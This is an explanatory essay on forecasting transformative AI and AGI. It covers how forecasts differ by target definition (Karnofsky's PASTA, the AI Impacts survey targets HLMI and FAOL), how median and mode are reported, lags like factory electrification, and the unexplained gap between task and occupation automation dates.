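# Forecasting transformative AI by first specifying what kind of AI is meant

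## What a forecast of transformative AI has to specify

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the Agricultural or the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined the term in 2016. The definition is based on an effect, which many kinds of machine might have. The better-known term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is defined by ability, as AI at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. Researchers, economists and professional forecasters have tried to predict when each will arrive by surveying experts, extrapolating the computing power used to train AI, running prediction platforms and modelling how AI might speed up its own development. Their dates range from 2026 to well past 2100, partly because they disagree about the technology and partly because they are answering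 different questions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be right, because the researcher is predicting when a system will first have a certain ability, while the economist is predicting when employment statistics will change. The first such system may exist only inside the company that built it.

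Economists do combine the two expectations. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gave 69 economists and several other groups three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the middle scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the fastest, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The average economist gave these two scenarios a combined probability of 61 per cent. Yet the economists expected growth of about 2.5 per cent a year, compared with roughly 2 per cent in official forecasts, and only 3.5 per cent even if the fastest scenario came true. Their reasons, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected in a summary under the same title, include the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. Karger and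 colleagues also found that the experts disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they disagreed about what capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

### The parts of a specification

Nobody can compare two dates, or check one, until the forecasters have settled these points:

- The tasks. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey team asked machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do more than 90 per cent of the tasks in O\*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves.
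- The people to beat. That team chose the median person paid to do the task in 2019. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a much higher bar in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) for what it calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which has to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- The cost. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, machines have to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", so a machine that matches a lawyer at ten times the fee does not count.
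- One system or many. The team behind *Forecasting AI Progress* let machines pass "collectively", which means that a thousand narrow programs could meet the definition between them, and Karnofsky's AI that automates science and technology may likewise be a set of systems.
- The method of construction. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that some people expect a few more years of scaling (training with more computing power and data) to produce AGI, while others think it needs fundamentally new approaches; a date that someone extrapolates from scaling holds only if scaling is enough.
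- Existence, deployment or effect. METR also lists a reported definition of AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in profits, which a brilliant system would fail if nobody bought it.
- The conditions. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that today's investment and scaling continue, and a forecaster who assumes no war, no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown may give a date years earlier than the same person's forecast with those risks included.

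Small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades. In the survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers dated the automation of every occupation about 70 years later than the automation of every task. Specialists also confuse the definitions. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues describes the bar in these surveys as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it sets a much lower bar than AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and human checking did not catch the error.

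### Existence, deployment and effect

Forecasts can refer to different stages of AI's use, which Sarma and colleagues see as a critical source of confusion. They distinguish three stages. A capability exists once some AI system has it, probably within the developer's organisation and perhaps before any test can establish it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include that capability. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast when it will transform society.

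The survey's organisers told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" when forecasting "full automation of labour", the question about every occupation. An occupation counts as soon as machines could do it better and more cheaply, even if no employer has bought one. Slow adoption therefore cannot explain the 70 years, at least for respondents who followed the instruction. The RAND review puts this forecast in the wrong stage by treating the question as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability.

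The usual evidence for how far apart the stages fall comes from the electrification of American factories. Sarma and colleagues put the lag between first adoption and sector-wide productivity gains at two to four decades, and older studies support this. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. In that last decade, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5 per cent a year, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent.

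David and Wright attribute the delay partly to the price of electricity, which fell substantially only after 1914–1917, and partly to existing steam- and water-powered plants, which still worked and were not profitable to replace. Many owners added electric motors to the old shafts and belts, with one motor turning a shaft for a whole group of machines. The larger savings came when firms built new factories in which every machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, these factories could be light, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work.

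*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the gains from electricity came slowly to the nation but very fast to places with cheap power. It compares industries that used a lot of energy with industries that used little, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away, from 1890 to 1940. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, the energy-intensive industries were already pulling ahead in 1900, and they reorganised their production within about ten years of electricity's arrival. Sarma and colleagues cite the paper in support of the long lag, but it confirms that lag only at the national level.

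If Fiszbein and colleagues are right, much of the electrical lag was due to price, so it matters whether an AI forecast specifies a cost. When a forecast gives the date a system can first do a job at any cost, the price still has to fall after that date. A forecast of when a system will be as cheap as a human worker already includes that delay. Cost is unlikely to be the only source of delay, though. Karger and colleagues told their respondents to count an ability only if AI had it as cheaply and as reliably as humans, and the economists still expected growth close to its past trend.

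Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI as for electricity. Software reaches users almost at once through the cloud, and nobody has to rebuild a factory first. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help deploy itself. The research group Convergence Analysis goes further, arguing that "adoption" is the wrong concept for AI agents that act on their own, because the pace of deployment would depend on the agents' goals and capabilities.

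However, counts of users are weak evidence for a short lag. In slides for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cited an early estimate that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. People can try a chatbot in an afternoon, but changing how a firm works, or what the law allows it to do, takes longer, and an economist's forecast depends on these slower changes.

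### Choosing a target worth forecasting

A good forecasting target tracks something important enough that knowing when it will happen would change what somebody does. It is concrete enough for two people to agree on whether it has happened, and it depends only on the AI, not on the state of the rest of the world.

Few targets meet all of these requirements. Transformative AI matters by definition, but nobody has settled how large a change would equal the Industrial Revolution, and whether AI causes one depends on laws, investment and politics as well as on the technology. Suppose this year's AI would take twelve years to transform the economy and next year's would take two. Next year's system transforms it, although this year's could have done so more slowly, and the definition doesn't settle which one counts as transformative.

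A target made up of tasks is more concrete and depends much less on the rest of the world, but it may come too late to be useful. The events a government would want warning of may happen years before machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI could become dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion before it meets any definition of AGI.

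In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) chose a forecasting target for its importance rather than its precision. The target is AI that could take over the world if its aims diverged from ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A reader objected that people will argue for years over whether AI has crossed such a line, as they have over AGI. Ord replied that a more precise target only moves the difficulty elsewhere. For example, a planner who has a date for when AI can replace 99 per cent of today's fully remote jobs still needs to forecast how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe. The date also depends on the last 1 per cent of jobs, some of which may stay with humans for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as legal responsibility or personal relationships.

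Ord's answer is convincing for someone deciding how to spend the next ten years, but it doesn't help identify which forecasters are accurate, because people can't score a forecast unless they agree on whether the event happened. A partial solution is to forecast several narrower abilities, the order in which they will arrive and the time between them. This suits a technology whose abilities grow unevenly, and planners often need this information.

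### Median, mode and probability by a given year

Even when the kind of AI is specified, "AGI in two years" can mean different things, because a forecaster spreads probability over many years and then reports a single number. That number could be the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50 per cent chance of having arrived, or the mode, the single most likely year. A forecast such as "20 per cent by 2030" instead gives the probability of arrival by a chosen date, taken from the same distribution.

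In AI forecasts the mode usually comes well before the median, because the curve is skewed to the right. The event cannot happen earlier than now, but it can happen very late or never, so the probability piles up in the near years and trails off in a long tail. An invented example:

| Period from now | Chance that the AI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
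| Year 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Year 2 | 15% | 20% |
| Year 3 | 12% | 32% |
| Year 4 | 10% | 42% |
| Year 5 | 8% | 50% |
| Years 6–10 | 20% | 70% |
| Years 11–30 | 20% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

This forecaster thinks the AI is most likely to arrive in the second year, but also sees an 80 per cent chance that it will not have arrived by the end of that year. The median falls at the end of year five, so two people with this same forecast could summarise it as "two years" and "five years". *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a post of April 2026, explains that the expected date is undefined if there is any chance that the AI never arrives. One can then average only over the cases in which it does arrive. If the last row of the table means "never", that average is about seven and a half years.

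Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published a forecast of this shape for TED-AI in January 2026. According to Ord, who reproduces it, the forecast peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then, and its median is 2030. The middle 80 per cent of the probability runs from 2027 to after 2050.

Newspapers have missed this difference. The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, when its most likely year was 2027. In the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland objects that several newspapers, including the *Guardian*, exaggerated the delay by comparing that mode with new dates of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

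The probability by a given year is often the most useful of these numbers for making a decision. Ord puts the chance that transformative AI comes within five years at about one in five, even though Ord's median is 2038. A book takes roughly five years to have an effect, so Ord estimates that a new book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain to come later.

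## Karnofsky's AI that automates science and technology

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. The post gave the background to Open Philanthropy's decision to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Since the comparison with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

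- Science. AI systems can fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology, and that technology becomes the main driver of a transition as large as the two revolutions.
- Jobs. AI systems can perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in the world in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
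- AI as the driver. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI becomes advanced enough to drive such a transition itself.

Only the description based on jobs specifies the tasks, the year and the cost. Applying the other descriptions requires either waiting for the transition or predicting it.

Karnofsky wanted the term to cover AI that lacks many human abilities. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world without being able to do most jobs. His 10 per cent figure assumed that there were many such routes to transformative AI. It also drew on long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were listing the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. None of the problems on their list clearly required many breakthroughs.

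Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who read the definition mistook it for the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, which is a much smaller change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being over recorded history. By these measures, the change after the first Industrial Revolution was far larger than the changes from the Black Death, the world wars or the later waves of industrialisation. In a footnote, he adds that the forecast requires only that AI has more or less locked in an impact of that size by the date given, even if the impact comes later. Somebody checking the forecast in 2036 might therefore have to judge whether such an impact was about to follow.

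Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found that writers were using "transformative" for changes of very different sizes, and proposed three levels. At every level the change is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group has the knowledge and resources to undo it. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

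| Level | Change the AI could bring | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Irreversible change in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Change extreme enough to show up in the measures of human progress and well-being | The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions |

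Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to "radically transformative AI" on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale. Their own "transformative AI" requires less change, so someone forecasting it should give an earlier date. The scale specifies the size of the change but not the kind of AI that causes it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought radical change could come from a single human-level intelligence or from many separate services that together perform most economically relevant tasks.

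### From an effect to a kind of AI

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1: What Kind of AI?* (August 2021) belongs to a series of blog posts arguing that this could be the most important century in human history. It introduces PASTA, the Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, as the kind of AI to look for. PASTA is AI that can take over essentially all the human work needed to speed up progress in science and technology.

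This definition is close to the 2016 description of AI that does the work of scientists, but it drops the requirement that the technology the AI develops go on to drive a revolution. AI counts as PASTA once it can do the work. The revolution becomes a prediction about PASTA, which people can accept or dispute separately from the forecast of when PASTA will arrive.

The prediction rests on the claim that the number of minds available to produce ideas limits innovation. Computers help, but as of 2021 people still had to do some of the work of having ideas and putting them into practice, and the number of people grows slowly. AI that does every step would remove that limit. It could make copies of itself, including temporary ones, and run them at different speeds. Some of the copies' ideas would be better and cheaper ways of making PASTA systems. The additional systems would produce more ideas,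 which would lead to still more systems, and science and technology would accelerate explosively.

Karnofsky's argument doesn't require AI that is smarter than people. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rewrites itself into something far more capable, might or might not happen. It is enough for the systems to be as good as humans at making more PASTA systems. But they must automate every step needed to advance science and technology, because if one step still requires a person, the supply of people still limits the pace.

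Karnofsky introduced PASTA partly to get rid of "unnecessary baggage" in the debate over AGI. An AI could meet the definition without matching humans at everything, and might be unable to teach seven-year-olds or run a restaurant. Something narrower than AGI "would be plenty" for the argument, because the feedback loop depends only on research. How much narrower is hard to say, because research involves reading, planning, criticism and managing other researchers, and Karnofsky expected AI to learn some of this through general abilities such as learning from textbooks. If AGI means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, then it includes the intellectual side of PASTA, so that side cannot come later than AGI.

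### One system or many

Karnofsky assumed that something like the machine learning of 2021 could produce PASTA. He used the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. Each win or loss slightly adjusted the strength of the connections in its artificial neural network. He then described a deliberately unrealistic version of this process for PASTA, in which an AI plays a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves include downloading papers, adding notes to a file and designing experiments, and a panel of human judges rates how much it is speeding up science.

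Karnofsky called this wildly impractical and expected developers to divide the work. They would train different AIs for different roles, such as writing papers or criticising the designs of manufacturing processes, partly on data from people who already do those things. "Manager" AIs would assign the work. "Judge" AIs would replace most of the human judging. One might be trained to recognise original ideas and another to find errors, and both would then help train an AI that writes papers. Other AIs could help train the judges, so that an AI that can see how often later researchers cited a paper might train one that has to assess originality from the paper alone.

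Karnofsky expected companies to build many systems for increasingly broad tasks, each with its own revenue, rather than a single project with PASTA as its goal. At some point "some set of" these systems would be able to do everything in science and technology that formerly required a human.

Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already described general ability as something a collection of systems could have. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from services AI already provides, such as translation and image recognition, and adds the service of developing new services. If the collection lacks an ability, it can build a system that has it. Drexler considers this general intelligence, even without an AGI agent, a single system that acts on its own goals and improves itself. The services can supply agents as one of their products.

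Drexler expected this to happen step by step. If AI gradually automates and speeds up all human tasks, it will do the same to the remaining human tasks in AI research. In 2019, programs could already search for better neural network designs, although people still had to define the range of designs to search. Drexler warned that focusing on full automation, which seemed relatively distant, could distract from the effect of partial automation on the speed of research.

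Drexler's construction is much the same as Karnofsky's, but Karnofsky gives more weight to the moment when automation is complete. For Karnofsky, humans are the bottleneck until a set of AIs can do everything, so the date on which the last human task is automated matters a great deal. For Drexler, automation approaches completeness and research speeds up along the way, with no particular day on which AI becomes general. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler contrasted the agent picture, in which takeoff is abrupt and depends on what one agent can do, with a managed though "potentially swift" takeoff that depends on the state of technology as a whole.

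PASTA would be harder to verify than a single AGI, which somebody could test directly. A judge would have to know what every relevant system can do, including those companies haven't released, and decide whether some combination of them leaves nothing for people to do. Karnofsky's wording seems to count a set of systems as PASTA once they collectively have the required abilities, even if rival companies own them and nobody has connected them. The world could therefore reach PASTA without anyone noticing and without the explosion starting.

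A set of AI systems can meet a given standard as early as a single system can, or earlier, because a single system counts as a set of one. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete answers. They asked when AI systems would "collectively" be able to do 90 per cent of the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. The median answer for a 50 per cent chance was 25 years, compared with 32.5 years for one broadly capable system.

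At 99 per cent of tasks, the median was 50 years for both the collection of systems and the single system. A combined distribution of the answers, which smooths out the preference for round numbers, gave about 50 years for the collection and 56 for the single system. These figures concern all paid work and do not measure research directly. But they suggest that allowing a collection of systems brings the date forward by years, whereas changing the wording of the survey questions in the previous section moved it by decades.

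### The dates and the evidence for them

A later post in the series, *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, gives Karnofsky's probabilities for reaching the target as more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The figure for 2036 is almost the same as the one from 2016, although the target had changed. Both are lower bounds, so they don't show whether the new target or five years of progress had altered Karnofsky's view. The post also defines the event loosely, as "something PASTA-like enough to qualify as transformative AI", so the forecast again depends partly on the AI's effect, which the new target had left out.

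Karnofsky argued in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that nobody can plot how capable AI is each year and extend the line to predict when PASTA will arrive. AI doesn't gain abilities in the order that children do; programs beat the best human chess players long before any could reliably tell a dog from a cat in a photograph. If AI progresses by matching the brains of insects, then mice, then monkeys, it may show hardly any scientific ability until just before it matches people. Karnofsky had also seen AI researchers disagree about whether the same result was huge or trivial.

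A forecaster therefore needs some other quantity that rises steadily and has a known connection to the event. Karnofsky's analogy is a pan of water that has warmed from 21 to 66 degrees Celsius. It shows no bubbles, yet one can predict that it will boil at 100. The quantity Karnofsky trusted most was computing power, through Cotra's estimate from the computing power of the brain. The remaining evidence came from forecasts of other events:

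| Forecast | Event | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | PASTA-like AI | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
| Open Philanthropy's, from past effort alone | AGI | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| AI researchers', in the 2017 survey | AI that does every task better and more cheaply than workers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |

The forecast from past effort uses as little information about AI as possible. It is like estimating the chance of sunrise tomorrow only from the number of days on which the sun has risen, except that the record here consists of failures. The report's main assumption is that people began trying to build AGI in 1956, and they have not succeeded. Thousands of years of failure would make success in the next few decades very unlikely, but 65 years of failure does not. Karnofsky used the result as a starting point, to show that a forecast of PASTA this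 century did not need extraordinary evidence.

An extrapolation of economic history, used for the same purpose, pointed to growth of more than 30 per cent a year beginning some time between 2043 and 2065. The post discloses that both analyses came from Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky was co-chief executive.

None of these forecasts is about PASTA, so Karnofsky had to infer from forecasts of AI that can do every task, including research. These give only a minimum probability of PASTA by a given date, because AI that can do research might arrive long before AI that can do everything. The survey was also a shaky source because its answers were inconsistent. Respondents asked specifically about AI research gave a median date of about 2104 for its automation, four decades after the median for every task, even though those tasks include AI research. Karnofsky concluded that the researchers had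 not thought very hard, and called the survey consistent with his forecast but "potentially not very informative".

### Is the target clear enough to forecast?

When Karnofsky posted the series on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that both "transformative AI" and "PASTA" were too unclear for a forecast date to mean much. The world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, the usual dates for the Industrial Revolution. It grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, and software was a necessary part of that growth. One could therefore argue that existing software already qualifies as transformative by comparison with the Industrial Revolution.

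The reader objected that the definition of PASTA doesn't say how much faster science has to go. AI might take over research so gradually that growth stays at familiar rates. A scientist of the past might think most of science is already automated, since computers now do the calculations, illustrations and simulations.

*The Wild and Wacky Claims of Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"*, a later essay on the same forum, makes a similar complaint about the whole series. It argues that readers can agree with a vague claim while meaning different things by it, and that critics have to supply the missing definitions before they can refute it. The essay's main target is the phrase "most important century", for which it finds no criterion. PASTA is less vague because its definition specifies an activity and a threshold, so readers can at least work out which interpretations are possible.

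Physical experiments are the hardest case for Karnofsky's definition of PASTA. In his imaginary training game, the AI works entirely on a computer, writing designs and instructions for experiments but not carrying them out. Yet the threshold is "everything" that formerly required a human, and laboratories need people to handle samples, repair instruments and look after animals. On a strict reading, PASTA needs robots that can do all of this, while on a loose reading it is enough for AI to do the thinking and send instructions to human technicians.

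The loose reading gives an earlier date but a weaker argument for an explosion in progress. If people still have to run the experiments and build the chips for new copies of the AI, the supply of workers and factories can limit progress, as the supply of researchers did before. Progress might still speed up enormously, since far more people could follow good instructions than could write them. The strict reading supports the explosion much better, but it requires forecasting progress in robotics too. Karnofsky's post doesn't choose between the two readings. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated AI research largely avoid the problem of physical work, because AI research is done mostly on computers.

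The size of the speed-up also depends on what "all" covers. Suppose a scientific result takes 100 hours of human work and AI does 90 of them at negligible cost. The same researchers could then produce ten times as many results, or a hundred times as many if AI did 99 of the hours. On these assumptions, science would accelerate dramatically well before AI did everything, and the last few per cent of automation would add the most speed. This counts against a smooth transition to full automation at ordinary growth rates.

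But the calculation assumes that human hours are the only limit. If a three-year project includes one year of waiting for clinical trial results, AI that removes all the human work only triples the pace. The calculation also assumes a fixed list of tasks. When computers took over calculation, scientists moved on to problems that needed far more calculation and new kinds of human work. The 2016 definition handled this problem by counting the jobs that existed in 2016. The definition of PASTA has no baseline year, so it is unclear whether AI has to do the research of 2021 or whatever research people are doing when it arrives.

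Karnofsky replied to the reader that the term "transformative AI" was indeed vague, and not something to give to superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Karnofsky still thought the term pointed at something important, and had not seen a better way to do that. On PASTA, Karnofsky believed that some degree of automation would make science progress faster than ever before, but granted that this was neither self-evident nor tightly proven.

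The reader then asked why a concept unsuitable for superforecasters was used in a series about forecasting the year transformative AI arrives. Readers can still use Karnofsky's probabilities to judge how seriously to take the possibility, which was Open Philanthropy's main use for them. But the forecasts can't be settled as right or wrong, because two people who agree on every fact about AI in 2036 could still disagree about whether PASTA exists. One might say it doesn't because laboratories still employ technicians, while the other might say it does because the technicians only follow the AI's instructions.

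## Surveys that ask AI researchers about every task and every occupation

Karnofsky took the AI researchers' dates from the first of four surveys. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked published AI researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Unlike PASTA, each target in these surveys is defined in a sentence or two that specifies the tasks, the people the AI must outperform and the cost. Even so, researchers give dates many decades apart for two targets that should be reached at about the same time.

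One of the targets, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), shares its name with an easier target in an older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014). The RAND review uses the older wording by mistake in place of the current one. The older survey's respondents were also an unusual group. Toby Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 were among the 100 most cited AI authors, while 72 came from a conference on AGI. The delegates at that conference had a response rate of 64 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for everyone invited, and typically gave earlier dates. Grace's team noted in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that the less demanding definitions in earlier surveys should produce earlier dates, other things being equal.

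### Who answered, and what they answered

In October 2023, Grace and eight colleagues surveyed people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 2,778 people took part, about 15 per cent of those contacted. The 2022 survey had covered only two of these venues, but people from the other four held similar opinions.

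Each respondent saw only some of the questions. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 1,714 people estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For full automation of labour (FAOL), 774 people estimated when, for every occupation, developers would be able to build machines that "carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people.

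Both groups received the instruction about feasibility and were also told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Neither definition restricts how the machines are built, so the dates cover any architecture, including those not yet invented.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2090. To turn these into a whole probability curve, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each set of three. Gamma distributions start at zero and have a long tail to the right, and two numbers, a shape and a scale, determine each curve. The team then averaged the fitted curves by taking the mean of their probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50 per cent.

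A minority of researchers with very late dates can delay the headline date, when the average probability reaches 50 per cent, by years. The headline date can therefore differ from the middle researcher's date. If 30 per cent of respondents think the event is centuries away, the average reaches 50 per cent only when the other 70 per cent are, on average, about 71 per cent sure that it has happened.

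Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, separates fitting curves from averaging them and notes that both involve judgement calls. The choice of curve can matter a lot. For example, an invented respondent gives 5 per cent at 10 years, 10 per cent at 20 years and 25 per cent at 50 years, with no answer for any later year. A gamma curve that fits these answers well reaches 50 per cent after about 115 years. A lognormal curve, another common choice for skewed quantities, fits nearly as well but reaches 50 per cent after about 150 years. Gamma curves also eventually climb to 100 per cent, so they can't represent someone who thinks the event may never happen.

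This matters more for FAOL than for HLMI. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 2023 survey's date for HLMI was 24 years away, well within that range, but its date for FAOL was 93 years away. For many of these respondents, the later part of the FAOL forecast therefore comes from the shape of the curve rather than from their answers.

### A gap of 69 years

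In the 2023 survey, the average forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The table compares these dates with those from the other surveys. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The fourth survey's dates in the table come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

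| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some accounts give 2059 as the HLMI date for 2022, because AI Impacts later corrected its data and code.)

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. From one survey to the next, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. Both surveys also asked about the same 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. The dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Researchers expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates had less room to move. Still, their expectations for particular tasks changed much less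 than their general sense of how far away human-level AI was.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to understand than the movement. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. HLMI therefore implies FAOL, and anyone who gives HLMI a 50 per cent chance by 2047 should give FAOL at least 50 per cent by then. The definition of FAOL itself uses the word "task" for a whole occupation. In 2016 Grace's team included the question about occupations as another way of asking for the same forecast.

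The answers contradict this logic. Respondents gave FAOL a 10 per cent chance by 2037 and a 50 per cent chance by 2116. A smooth curve through those two points gives about 16 per cent by 2047. The shape of the fitted tail cannot fully explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the 10 per cent dates already differ, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

### Possible explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but they list some differences between the questions. For example, only respondents who answered about HLMI were told to assume that human science would continue "without major negative disruption". Those who answered about FAOL could include wars, pandemics and economic collapse in their forecasts.

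A rough calculation suggests that this cannot explain much. Suppose the two targets are the same event, and that a disruption would prevent it. The probability of the event by 2047 is then 50 per cent multiplied by the chance that no disruption occurs. For the result to be 16 per cent, that chance would have to be about a third, so researchers would have to think a disaster that stops AI research by 2047 has about a two-thirds chance of happening. That seems unlikely, because the same researchers thought 33 of 39 specific tasks would probably be feasible within ten years.

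Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would adopt the machines. Grace and colleagues raised this possibility in the 2024 preprint of their paper, based on their experience testing the questions. But electric motors took two to four decades to be adopted, and a similar delay would explain at most a little over half of the gap.

The preprint also suggests that people think of physical work, such as plumbing, when they read "occupation", but may think only of desk work when they read "task". Two results from the same survey count against this as the main cause. Respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, seven years before they expected HLMI. And when people in the FAOL group had to name an existing job that would be among the last to be automated, they mostly did not choose manual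 work. The most common category was computer and mathematical occupations, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts, media and sport (39). Some of these jobs, such as surgeon and laboratory scientist, do involve working with one's hands, though programming and management don't.

Respondents may also read "every" loosely. With a minute to answer, they may picture a machine that is generally better than people, without searching for the hardest task. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, raising the bar from 90 to 99 per cent of paid tasks added up to 25 years to the median date. If most people answered the HLMI question with something like 90 per cent of tasks in mind, and the FAOL question with the very last job in mind, the two forecasts would differ by some decades.

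The order of the questions would have pushed answers in the same direction. Before reaching FAOL, respondents had to estimate when four occupations would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. Someone who has just written "judge, 80 years" can't consistently write 30 years for all occupations. The HLMI group wasn't asked these questions first, so nothing reminded them of the jobs that are hardest to automate.

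This seems to be the most promising explanation, and the list of 39 tasks gives it some support. The task that researchers expected last was solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. They put it 27 years away, three years after they expected machines to be able to do every task. Both forecasts could be right, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem that no mathematician has solved. But as with the occupations, researchers gave a specific, hard example a later date than the category that contains it.

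The later dates aren't necessarily better. Naming the hardest case may remind people of an obstacle they had forgotten, or it may lead them to overestimate that obstacle. The researchers' own experience fits the earlier date better. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their area of AI had come since they began working in it. Extending that rate in a straight line gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL.

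### Asking for a year or for a probability

Wording also affects forecasts for the same target. Half the respondents received fixed years and gave probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). The other half received probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent and gave the number of years. If respondents had settled forecasts in mind, both forms would produce the same curve.

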